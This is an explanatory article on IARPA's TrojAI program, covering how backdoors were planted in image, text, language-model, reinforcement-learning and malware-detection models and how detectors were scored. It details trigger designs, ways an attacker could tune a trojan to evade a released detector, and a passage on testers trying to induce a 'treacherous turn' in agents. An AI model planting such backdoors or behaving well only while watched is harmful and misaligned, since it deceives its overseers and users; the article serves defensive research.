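# The IARPA TrojAI program: testing whether hidden backdoors in neural networks can be detected

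## The problem IARPA set and who worked on it

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The program tested whether software could inspect a finished neural network and detect malicious behaviour that somebody had hidden in it. From 2020 to the end of 2024, IARPA funded four teams of companies, institutes and universities to write such software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other laboratories built models with and without hidden behaviours and ran the teams' software on them. The program is separate from the security company also named TrojAI.

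### A stop sign with a sticker on it

A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Many researchers call a trojan a "backdoor".

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field its standard example in *BadNets*. They trained an existing type of detection network on a public set of 8,612 traffic-sign images to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Without changing the network's design, they added copies of stop signs to the training images, with a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trojaned network averaged 89.3 percent accuracy on clean images, against 90.0 percent for a network trained without the added images. It classified 90.3 percent of the stop signs with the yellow square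 as speed-limit signs. Stickers showing a bomb or a flower worked slightly better, at 94.2 and 93.7 percent. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

In this trojan, stop signs are the source class, the class whose images the trigger affects, and speed-limit signs are the target class, the wrong answer the attacker wants. Some trojans have no single source class, and their trigger makes the model assign an image of any class to the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the yellow square, it is 90.3 percent. Kristopher Reese, the IARPA manager who ran TrojAI in its later years, put the ASR of some of the program's own test models at 90 to 95 percent in an interview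 for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

Ordinary testing does not expose such a model, and the reason is clearest in the formal version that Gu and colleagues gave of the attacker's aims. Write F_adv for the network that the attacker hands over, F_honest for the one that honest training would have produced, and F(x) for the class that a network picks for input x. Let a* be the lowest accuracy that the buyer will accept on a private set of test images. The attacker needs two things:

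- accuracy of F_adv on the buyer's test images ≥ a*
- F_adv(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every input x that contains the trigger

The buyer can check only the first condition, because the test images contain no triggers. A good test score is therefore no evidence about the second.

The attack works best if the trigger is rare in normal use, so that nobody sets it off by accident, and if the attacker can produce it at will. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

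Models without trojans also make mistakes, which complicates the search. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that an untampered model misclassifies it. It exploits a weakness that arose in ordinary training, whereas an attacker inserts a trojan deliberately, but in both cases a small patch on an image can change the model's answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false alarms from such weaknesses as a major problem throughout the program. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan, or it may simply be badly trained. The laboratories that built the test models tried to reduce the confusion by making the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, but some confusion remained, and the teams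 had to add filters to their detectors.

### The buyer's position

IARPA framed the problem from the position of a customer who already has the model. According to the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the solicitation under which teams applied, this customer has commissioned, bought or downloaded a complete model and must decide whether it is safe to deploy. The customer can run the network, has its architecture, weights (the numbers set during training) and source code, and may have a few clean sample inputs. The customer does not have the training data, a record of how training went or an example of the trigger. A detector had to work from the same material and return a single probability that the model contains a trojan.

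The Army Research Office judged the more obvious defence, guarding or cleaning the training data, to be impractical, since modern training sets can hold a billion crowdsourced items and the user often doesn't train the model. Many developers also start from someone else's published model and retrain part of it for a new task (transfer learning), and a trojan can survive that retraining.

The trojan in *BadNets* survived retraining as a loss of accuracy on triggered images, which is weaker evidence than the stop-sign result. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned US network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9 percent accurate on clean images and 61.6 percent on triggered ones, while an equivalent network without the trojan lost only about 2.5 points when the sticker was present. For a larger loss, the attacker had to prepare the US network before retraining,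 by increasing 20-fold the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1 percent, but accuracy on clean ones also dropped, to 68.3 percent.

Reese and colleagues give much the same reasons for the choice in 2026, and add that work on finished models teaches researchers about how networks operate internally. They also point out that developers who train their own models are still at risk, because nobody can check every item in a training set drawn from the web. Inspecting the finished model could help those developers too. The urgency of the problem is less certain. Most publicly disclosed cases of model poisoning are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, though the program's founders expected the threat to grow.

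Several kinds of defence fell outside the terms. The Army Research Office excluded any method that:

- searches the training data for poison, or reads the training logs
- needs a human to look at the model and make the final judgement
- tries every possible trigger by brute force
- compares the model with a copy known to be clean
- depends on knowing how the attacker inserted the trojan

Teams were also not supposed to invent new attacks, though the testers could use any that others published. Reese and colleagues note some later work on finding poisoned data, but it remained a minor part of the program.

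An attacker can hide a trojan in a network's architecture, for instance in a modified activation function or pooling layer, without changing the data or weights. Reese and colleagues call this route less common but highly insidious. Gu and colleagues had assumed that attackers would not change the architecture, because the buyer usually specifies it. The Army Research Office planned to begin with mislabelled training data, and mentioned correctly labelled but specially crafted data and direct edits to the weights as possible later additions. Its examples did not include architectural changes, but Reese and colleagues give them a section in the final report's chapter on testing, among the ways of placing a trojan in a model.

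Detection methods existed in 2019, but the Army Research Office found that none suited the buyer's position. Some methods looked for odd clusters in the training data, which the buyer does not have. Others tested whether a given input carried a trigger, which requires catching a triggered input first. A third group searched for changes to an image that would switch the model's answer. These came closer to what the buyer needed, but they looked for triggers at fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower left corner, whereas a sticker on a real sign moves around the picture and changes shape with the viewing angle. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, presented an open-source tool for producing trojaned models in bulk and used it to make a large set of trojaned classifiers for handwritten digits, about the simplest image task. Neural Cleanse, a well-known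 detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, found anomalies in only roughly 18 percent of them.

### From a two-year plan to a final report in 2026

IARPA first made the project public in December 2018 and took comments from industry, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It held a proposers' day for interested teams on 26 February 2019. The Army Research Office, its contracting partner, issued the solicitation on 2 May, with full proposals due on 25 July. Jeffrey Alstott was the first program manager, and work began in 2020.

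IARPA planned the program for 24 months, with second-year funding dependent on first-year results. It does not appear to have published the program's cost. The nearest thing to a budget is in the solicitation, where IARPA estimated that funding across all teams would support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. That estimate was for the original two-year plan, so it is a poor guide to the final cost.

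The first task was deliberately simple. Detectors would examine five-class image classifiers, half of which were trojaned, and every trigger would be a polygon of one colour on the surface of the object. The Army Research Office set the target as a cross-entropy of 0.347. Cross-entropy gives a detector a penalty of −log p when it assigns probability p to the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that always assigns 50 percent scores 0.693 and a perfect one scores 0, so the target was halfway between them. A detector would just meet it by assigning the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent every time. Once the teams had reached the target together, they could move on to a harder task.

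In the original plan, the Army Research Office had sketched some harder stages, including ones on audio and ones in which only 2 percent of the models would carry a trojan. The final report lists no audio dataset, and about half of the 19,264 models that the testers built for the rounds contained trojans. The even split makes detectors easier to compare, but it makes their alarms look more reliable than they would be for a buyer who expects trojans to be rare. If a detector is right 90 percent of the time on trojaned and clean models alike, nine in ten of its alarms are genuine with an even split, but fewer than one in six are when 2 percent of models are trojaned.

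IARPA extended the program into a second phase in 2022. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) reports that its team, with SRI International and Stony Brook University, was selected that October. The second phase extended detection to more fields and added mitigation, the attempt to remove a trojan while keeping the model useful, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. The program began with images and expanded to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models. IARPA had not specifically foreseen the work on large language models in its solicitation, and that work became possible after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023.

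The four contracted teams finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL Media, and the testing laboratories expected to finish early in 2025. It was then uncertain whether the laboratories' report would be public, but IARPA later published it, dated 23 January 2026.

### The teams

IARPA calls the research teams it funds "performers". Each of the four teams had a lead organisation, and three relied heavily on universities. The table lists the universities of the team members who co-wrote the final report.

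| Lead organisation | Universities in the team |
|---|---|
| ARM, the chip designer | University of California San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County |
| International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) | None listed |
| Peraton, a defence contractor (earlier Perspecta) | Purdue University; University of Massachusetts; Indiana University Bloomington |
| SRI International, a non-profit research institute | Boston University; Stony Brook University |

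NIST hosted the public leaderboard and ran the detectors on models that the detectors' developers could not see. Its testing partners were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes all four organisations as building the datasets and analysing how the detectors perform. Two of the three people who wrote the early tool for making trojaned models, Ashcraft and Fendley, were on the APL team.

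The Army Research Office told applicants that they would not be competing with one another. They would hold weekly calls, share their methods and release their code, and IARPA would choose them based on how well their contributions fitted together. But the leaderboard ranked them by name, and Reese and colleagues describe the resulting atmosphere as competitive but transparent. Researchers without a contract could also submit detectors and download the published models. Reese and colleagues had hoped more of them would take part, but groups outside the program did use the datasets. Reese cites the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning models.

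## How detectors were tested on hidden models

NIST kept the hidden test models on machines that the teams could not log in to. A round began when NIST published a set of models labelled as trojaned or clean. The teams built detectors using those examples and sent the software to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models and returned a score. Sending the teams the test models would have been simpler, but Reese and colleagues explain that people might then have worked out the answers by hand, and the program's goal was software that could detect trojans without human help.

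### One submission, from download to score

The first round, image-classification-jun2020, had the simplest procedure. The teams downloaded 1,000 image classifiers, each of which sorted invented traffic signs into five classes with over 99 percent accuracy. According to NIST's page of the same name, each model came in its own folder with a label (trojaned or clean) and example images it had not been trained on.

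A team then wrote its detector and packed it into a container, a file that bundles a program with the software it needs, so that it should run the same way on any machine. The testers chose the Singularity format over the better-known Docker partly because Singularity containers run without administrator rights, and NIST was running what Reese and colleagues call "somewhat untrusted code" on government computers. For the same reason, each team had to name a contact at its institution.

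To submit, the team uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account. Policy forbade incoming connections to the test system, so the system checked the account about every ten minutes. A team could first try its container on the Smoke Test Server, which was only for finding software faults. This server used a few of the public models and, according to NIST's *System Architecture*, stopped after 30 minutes.

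For the official run, NIST copied the container into a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with no network connection and ran it once for each hidden model. If the detector ran out of time or gave an unreadable answer, NIST entered a probability of 0.5 for that model, according to *Submission*, its instructions for teams. NIST also suppressed everything the detector printed, because a detector could otherwise have copied information about the hidden models into its log.

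In the first round, detectors had 24 hours to examine 100 hidden models, or about 15 minutes each. By October 2020, they had 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes each.

The score then appeared on the public leaderboard, and the team could submit again after roughly 12 hours, depending on how busy the machines were.

From the ninth round, NIST also required each detector to have a "configure" mode that relearns its internal parameters from a new set of training models. Developers had to list the settings they had tuned by hand and the permitted range of each. Testers could vary those settings to see how much the results depended on them, and other people could adapt the software to their own models. Teams whose software did not yet meet these requirements could still run it on the same hidden models through a separate development leaderboard, but the official results included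 only software that met them.

### Three sets of models, and how scores leak

For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets hidden. They used the test set for leaderboard scores and the holdout set to check whether a detector did as well on models not used for those scores.

The holdout set was necessary because a team can learn a little about the test set from its scores, even if it never sees the models. If a team spends weeks changing one setting at a time, resubmitting, and keeping the changes that improve its score, its detector gradually fits the quirks of those particular models. Reese and colleagues call this "manual gradient ascent", after the way training software improves a network in small steps.

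Repeated submissions can greatly inflate a team's best score when the test set is small. Suppose 20 versions of a detector, each right about 80 percent of the time in the long run, are tested on 100 models. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 87 percent by luck. The real gain would be smaller because versions of a single detector make many of the same errors. A team submitting every 12 hours could make 20 attempts in ten days, whereas the U.S. Army Research Office had planned for tests at most once a week.

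NIST first used a holdout set for this purpose in the summer of 2020. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists holdout results for five runs of detectors that had met the first-round target, a cross-entropy of 0.347, on the test set. Three met it again, and the other two missed it, with scores of 0.399 and 0.414. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. The two misses are weak evidence of overfitting in any case. NIST gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 for each, and if that is a plus-or-minus figure, both scores are compatible with meeting the target. NIST later kept old rounds open to new submissions, and the testers ran the holdout sets when they thought a check worthwhile. (The section on transfer tests covers the overfitting they measured.)

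### 19,264 models in 27 datasets

The program's 27 datasets contain 19,264 models. Some cybersecurity and reinforcement learning models have only a few small layers, while the language models have up to 9 billion parameters. The three language-model datasets hold 194 models, about 1 percent of the total, but take up a quarter of the datasets' combined 3,259 gigabytes.

Reese and colleagues list another 28,235 models that the testers trained but left out of the rounds. According to NIST's catalogue entry for these models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras and others fell short of the required accuracy or attack success rate. The rounds therefore tested detectors mainly on trojans that worked well, which are also the ones an attacker would want.

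The number of training models fell a great deal over the program, though not steadily. The table gives some of the rounds.

| Date | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of text | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | None |
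| March 2024 | Detecting botnet traffic | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | None |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | None |
| October 2024 | Removing trojans from language models | 2 | 21 | None |

The reduction was deliberate. With a thousand labelled examples, a team can train a classifier to recognise the differences between trojaned and clean models in that collection, but a real buyer will rarely have such a collection. Reese and colleagues wanted detectors that could adjust to a new kind of model from very few examples, in some rounds one clean and one trojaned. In 2019, the Army Research Office had suggested a harsher stage with only three public models, all clean. The language-model rounds probably also had fewer examples because fine-tuning even the smaller language models took a lot of computing power.

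Detector scores are coarse when the hidden test set is small. The April 2024 round had 12 test models. If half were trojaned, a detector's AUC depends on 36 comparisons between a trojaned model and a clean one, and getting a single comparison wrong lowers the AUC by almost 0.03. That round also had no holdout set, so its results warrant more caution than those of the early image rounds.

The testers also used each dataset to study what makes a trojan hard to find. In June 2020 they varied the network architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of the target class's training images that carried the trigger. They planned for the trigger to cover about 6 or 20 percent of the sign and to appear in about 10 or 50 percent of those images. NIST plotted detectors' errors against these three factors and found no strong relationship with any of them.

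### From cross-entropy to AUC

For most of the early rounds, the leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For N models, let yᵢ be 1 if model i is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and let pᵢ be the detector's probability that it is trojaned. Then, with natural logarithms,

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each model. The penalty rises steeply for confident errors. If a detector gives a clean model a 90 percent probability of being trojaned, the penalty is 2.30. At 99 percent it is 4.61, and at 100 percent it is infinite.

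If a detector examines ten models, gives 99 percent to its chosen answer each time, and is right about nine, its loss is 0.01 for each correct answer and 4.61 for the wrong one, for a mean of about 0.47. If its confidence is capped at 90 percent, the loss is 0.105 for each correct answer and 2.30 for the wrong one, and the mean falls to about 0.33. The detector makes the same ten decisions in both cases, but it meets the first-round target only with the cap.

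The teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which Reese and colleagues call clipping. They also spent a lot of time on calibration, making stated probabilities match how often the detector is right. Calibration is useful to a buyer, since a detector that is right nine times in ten should report 90 percent confidence, and the Army Research Office had chosen cross-entropy because it rewards accurate probabilities. But teams could now improve their scores without getting better at detecting backdoors.

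A few wrong labels can also add a lot to a detector's cross-entropy. Because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models in the first round were labelled as trojaned but contained no trigger. Those labels would add 0.09 to the mean cross-entropy of a detector that correctly called both models clean with 99 percent confidence, which is over a quarter of the 0.347 allowed.

The program eventually made AUC its main measure for detection. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. With m trojaned and n clean models, there are m × n ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and

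AUC = (pairs in which the trojaned model scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

NIST calculates the figure differently. It moves the threshold for raising an alarm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models falsely flagged, and measures the area under the curve. The curve is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and AUC is short for "area under the curve". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If five of the ten models in the example are trojaned, the AUC is 0.90 both before and after the cap.

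AUC has another advantage when trojans are rare. A detector that outputs a probability of 2 percent for every model detects nothing, but if 2 percent of the models are trojaned, its cross-entropy is only 0.098, which looks excellent. The Army Research Office would have had to set a separate target of 0.049 for a stage with so few trojaned models. The same detector's AUC is 0.5 whatever the share of trojaned models.

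AUC does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are usable. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.52 and every clean one 0.51 has a perfect AUC, but a buyer who rejects anything above 0.5 would reject every model. Its cross-entropy would be 0.68, barely better than guessing. Someone checking a single model needs a sensible threshold as well as a good ranking, and the threshold has to come from other models of the same kind.

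### False alarms from clean models

The Army Research Office expected false alarms from adversarial examples from the start and planned to make them rarer in two ways.

TrojAI narrowed what counted as a trojan by requiring triggers to exceed a minimum size and work across different viewing angles and lighting. In the first stage, a trigger also had to make the model give the same wrong answer for images of every class. These conditions exclude some adversarial examples, though others can still meet all of them.

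It also wanted the testers to train models to resist adversarial examples wherever possible, and the need was clear by the second round. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, announced that the program would move straight to the third round, partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". The third-round models had the same design as those of the second, with adversarial training added. This technique repeatedly alters training images in ways that mislead the network, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. The testers used two versions at various strengths to see whether adversarial training affected detection.

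None of this solved the problem. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can use an adversarial perturbation as the trigger, which makes a planted trojan hard to tell from a natural error by its effects. The Army Research Office had hoped that a trojan would distort the model's boundary between classes differently than a natural error does, so that a detector could separate them by the shape of the error.

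### Models that share a parent

Some test models were easier to judge because the testers had fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two clean models trained for the same task can have very different weights, and this variation can hide the trace of a trojan. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a finished model. If every model in a round comes from the same parent, a detector can subtract the parent's weights and look for anything odd in the difference.

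Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis, which looks for trojans in the stored weights, suited fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, worked better on models trained from scratch. The testers therefore trained models from scratch whenever they could. The object-detection rounds were among the first for which they used public pre-trained models, and every language-model round relied on fine-tuning. The April 2024 training set, for instance, consists of versions of Meta's Llama 2, according to its entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

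Fine-tuned models are easier to check for trojans, but they are also a realistic test. An attacker can download a popular model from a site such as Hugging Face, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name. A buyer who recognises the original could subtract its weights from those of the altered model. This isn't possible for a buyer whose model was trained privately from scratch, so good results for weight analysis on fine-tuned models are weak evidence that it would work there.

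### Unseen models and familiar attacks

The detectors had not seen the hidden models before, but the Army Research Office planned to generate them in the same way as the public models for each stage, and to tell the teams at the start what kinds of trigger were possible. For the first stage, which used single-coloured polygons as triggers, it also gave the maximum number of sides, 12. A high score is therefore good evidence that a detector can find trojans of the announced kind in new models from the same process. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

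A real attacker would not announce the kind of trigger and could also adapt to the detector. Since the teams were to release their code, an attacker could run a detector on a trojaned model repeatedly, changing the trojan until the detector no longer flagged the model. The rounds did not include such an attacker, because the testers fixed the hidden models before the submissions arrived and the teams were not allowed to invent new attacks.

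The testers also adapted between rounds. While preparing cyber-apk-nov2023, a round on models that recognise malicious Android apps, they tried existing detection methods on their trojaned models to make the round difficult. The best detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. The testers had not designed that attack to beat that detector, and an attacker who did could probably lower the AUC further.

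## The triggers planted in the test models

In the rounds that Reese and colleagues describe, the testers planted trojans by poisoning the training data, much as Gu and colleagues had in *BadNets*. The rounds did not include trojans hidden in a network's architecture, which Reese and colleagues considered easier to discover because a buyer can compare the design with the published one and ask the seller to explain any difference.

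### Images: polygons and colour filters

To make a training image, the testers pasted an invented traffic sign onto a photograph of a road. The first-round triggers were the polygons that the U.S. Army Research Office had planned. Each polygon had a random colour, and the triggers worked on signs of every class.

The second round added colour-filter triggers, which have no shape or position. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, each trojan in that round responded either to polygons or to filters modelled on Instagram's, such as Nashville and Lomo. A filter changes the whole picture, for instance by giving it a sepia tone, whereas many detectors searched for a compact patch that would switch the model's answer.

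The second round also varied whether a trojan affected one, two or all classes. A trigger with a single source class gives a detector more possibilities to check. For the largest models in the round, which had 25 classes, a detector has 25 possible target classes to try if the trigger works on every class, but 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of source and target if it works on only one.

Triggers with one source class also needed more care to plant. A network can learn to associate the polygon alone with the target class, whatever sign it is on. To prevent this, the testers also put the trigger on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels on those images. They also added decoys, which were triggers of the wrong kind that had no effect on the label. The network then had to learn the combination of sign and polygon, so it would still classify the wrong sign correctly when the right polygon was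 on it.

In the fourth round, announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020), a model could contain several triggers, and a trigger could have further conditions. Some polygons changed the model's answer only in one position, such as the bottom left of the sign, and others only in one colour, such as red.

Reese and colleagues report up to four triggers in one model, each with a source class and a target class. One trigger might change class 2 to class 3 while another changed class 5 to class 1. Two triggers could also share a source class, with a red polygon changing class 2 to class 3 and a blue one changing it to class 4. The testers used at most two targets for one source. Four triggers was also a practical limit, because adding more could increase the ordinary misclassifications that detectors mistake for trojans.

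### Object detection: missing and misplaced boxes

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. The testers could reuse their image software for this task and plant new behaviours involving the boxes. A trigger could make the detector delete a box, add one where there was no object, move one, or change its label.

Reese and colleagues show a deletion trigger in a photograph of several zebras, where the model finds every zebra except the one with the patch on it. Other triggers affected every object of a class at once, and the testers could place these in the background, away from the objects. Deletion is difficult for detection methods that look for a switch from one label to another, because the deleted object gets no label.

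NIST lists two image sources for the February 2023 round: synthetic scenes built from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and real aerial images from DOTA. In one of the real images, the trigger sits in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. The testers also gave some polygons a texture instead of a flat colour, which made them harder to reconstruct.

### Text: words and short phrases

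The early text models did one of three tasks. Sentiment classifiers judged whether a passage was positive or negative, entity-recognition models picked out items such as names of people and places, and question-answering models marked the words in a passage that answered a question. NIST describes the dataset nlp-summary-jan2022 as a mixture of these three tasks. Despite its name, it contains no models that summarise text.

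The triggers were single words or short phrases inserted somewhere in the input, and the testers wrote the first ones by hand. Some were meaningless combinations of words, which are unlikely to turn up by accident but which a reader may notice. Others were common idioms, which attract less attention, but an ordinary user might type one and unintentionally set off the trojan.

The program did not try a text trigger that changes a whole passage, as the colour filter changes a whole image. Such a trigger might be a shift to a very formal style, with no particular word activating the backdoor. The text rounds therefore provide no direct evidence that detectors could find this kind of trigger.

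### Language models: from fixed replies to advertisements

The first language-model round, in April 2024, used triggers that NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* calls "text based call and response". When the input contained a certain word or phrase, the model was supposed to produce a fixed reply. The testers made the models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuning all the weights in half of them and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the other half. NIST's page lists only two training models, both trojaned, although the final report's table counts 12. NIST referred the teams to the public models on Hugging Face for clean examples.

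These trojans were very easy to detect. One of the triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and in ordinary text many different tokens could follow "mercury", which can mean a planet, a metal or a god. But the full trigger phrase appeared many times in the fine-tuning data and only rarely in the earlier training data, so when the testers gave the model the word "mercury" alone, it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". The fixed replies had the same flaw, and the model would often complete one after producing its first token.

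This flaw makes the search for a trigger far smaller. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences. If the model supplies the second and third tokens of the trigger, a detector only needs to try the 32,000 first tokens and look for continuations that the model predicts with suspiciously high confidence.

For the October 2024 round, the testers replaced the fixed replies with a change in the model's behaviour. They used another Llama model to create training data in which a question could have both a normal answer and a trojaned one, and the new models learned the difference between the two. In one trojan, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The testers found that the model could write advertisements that were not in its training data, and that these were often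 relevant to the question.

The trigger was still an exact word or phrase, so a detector could search for it as before, but it could no longer confirm that it had found the trigger by looking for one particular reply. Reese and colleagues also discuss research by Grimes and colleagues on trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. The two language-model detection rounds did not test detectors on this type of trojan, because their triggers depended on exact wording.

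### Reinforcement learning: an agent rewarded for entering lava

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it numerical rewards. An attacker who controls the training can change these rewards, as there is no fixed set of labelled examples to alter. Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated this on Atari games in 2020, with a grey square in the corner of the screen as the trigger. The testers thought this was too similar to their image trojans, so they built most of their own tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds in which the agent reads numbers describing the squares around it.

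In LavaWorld, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and entering the lava ends the attempt. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It sees only a 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, each described by three numbers.

In the normal game, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps it has taken and T is the most it is allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, arriving at step 20 earns 0.82 and arriving at step 60 earns 0.46, so training favours short routes.

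The trigger changes all the numbers the agent reads. Instead of the normal observation o, the agent receives a × o + b, where the attacker chooses a and b. During training, some games are normal and others contain the trigger, and the rewards differ between the two.

| What the agent does | Reward without the trigger | Reward with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1 − 0.9t/T | 0 |
| Enters lava | 0 | Positive, and larger the sooner it happens |
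| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The trojaned agent learns to walk to the goal when the numbers are normal and into the lava when they are not. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works with two network designs. Trojaned agents reached the goal in 98 to 99 percent of normal games, against 98 percent for clean agents, and entered the lava in 98 percent of triggered ones. These figures cover only agents that had learned the intended behaviour, which many training runs failed to produce. The paper's formula for the altered reward would give a triggered agent a reward for reaching the goal late and none for entering the lava. The table instead follows the paper's description in words, which also fits its results.

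To use the LavaWorld trigger, an attacker has to alter the sensor's output before it reaches the network. An attacker with that much access might not need a trojan. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) had proposed triggers that can occur in the environment itself, and the testers used this idea in their other three environments.

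Randomized LavaWorld scatters the lava at random, leaving at least one safe path. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which rarely appears by chance. Once the agent has seen the cross, the rewards change for the rest of the game, and only the five squares of the cross give a reward. The testers could also add the cross deliberately during training, because waiting for it to appear by chance would have taken too long.

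In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a starting room, goes down a corridor and must turn left or right towards a matching object. The first object is out of view by then, so the agent has to remember it. The walls have random colours, and the trigger is a particular pattern of them, such as grey squares at the end of the corridor. Seeing the trigger reverses the reward, so the agent learns to choose the wrong object. The agent has to remember the trigger too, because it is out of view by the time the agent reaches either object. The testers thought that a network with a memory might be harder for detectors to examine, though they accepted a later criticism that the original MiniGrid task needs very little memory.

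The fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, simulates a small wheeled vehicle that drives towards a green target and avoids a red obstacle, using a simulated lidar that measures the direction and distance of surrounding objects. Other objects normally wander at random. If they move in formation with the vehicle, for example by flanking it or following behind, the trojan makes it pursue the obstacle instead of the target. An attacker would need only to control some of these objects to activate the trojan, with no access to the vehicle's sensors or software. Ashcraft and colleagues found that such natural triggers could take more effort to plant and be harder for agents to learn, but that basic data poisoning was still enough.

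The testers also tried to produce a trojan without planting one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the possibility that an AI system behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues a different aim once they can't. The testers built simple environments with an observer, either a signal or another agent, and set the rewards so that an agent would earn more by making such a turn. Reese and colleagues report that none of the agents developed one through ordinary training. The testers could easily plant similar behaviour by altering the training data or having the agent imitate examples. This result is weak evidence about more capable systems because the agents and environments were so simple.

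The testers only briefly studied trojans in groups of agents. They thought that several agents might divide up a malicious task or work together to hide it, which could make the trojan harder to identify. Ashcraft and Karra had planted a trojan in one agent in Pursuit, a multi-agent game, but the testers had other obligations and did little to extend this work. None of the program's four reinforcement-learning datasets is multi-agent.

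### Cybersecurity: triggers that leave a working file

Many of the program's cybersecurity models take a numerical summary of a file as input instead of the file itself. A trigger designer could easily choose numbers that fool the model but that no real file could produce, so the testers restricted the triggers to changes that an attacker could make in practice. Reese and colleagues describe the triggers in five of the six cybersecurity datasets, all except cyber-git-dec2024. Two of the five concern network traffic and share a row in the table.

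| Model's task | What the model reads | What the trigger can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones | 135 numbers, such as the page count | 3 to 30 of the numbers, if a valid PDF could have them |
| Tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones | Yes-or-no features of the app | Hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest |
| Tell botnet traffic from ordinary traffic | The first 784 bytes of a session | Bytes in the packets' contents, but not their headers |
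| Identify the packer used on Windows malware | The file's raw bytes | A new section added to the file |

In the PDF, Android and network rounds, the testers put the trigger only into harmless samples and left the labels correct. A model trained on this data learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a sample is harmless, so an attacker can disguise malware by adding the trigger. Checking the training labels would not reveal the backdoor.

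The Android models were trained on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps collected between 2010 and 2012, so the malware they cover is fairly old. An attacker can add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists the hardware and permissions the app needs, without rewriting the program.

The network models treated the 784 bytes as a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, so the testers could use standard image networks. In March 2024, a month after the first version of this round, they released a second with the machines' addresses randomised. The earlier models could have learned to recognise particular addresses instead of the botnet traffic.

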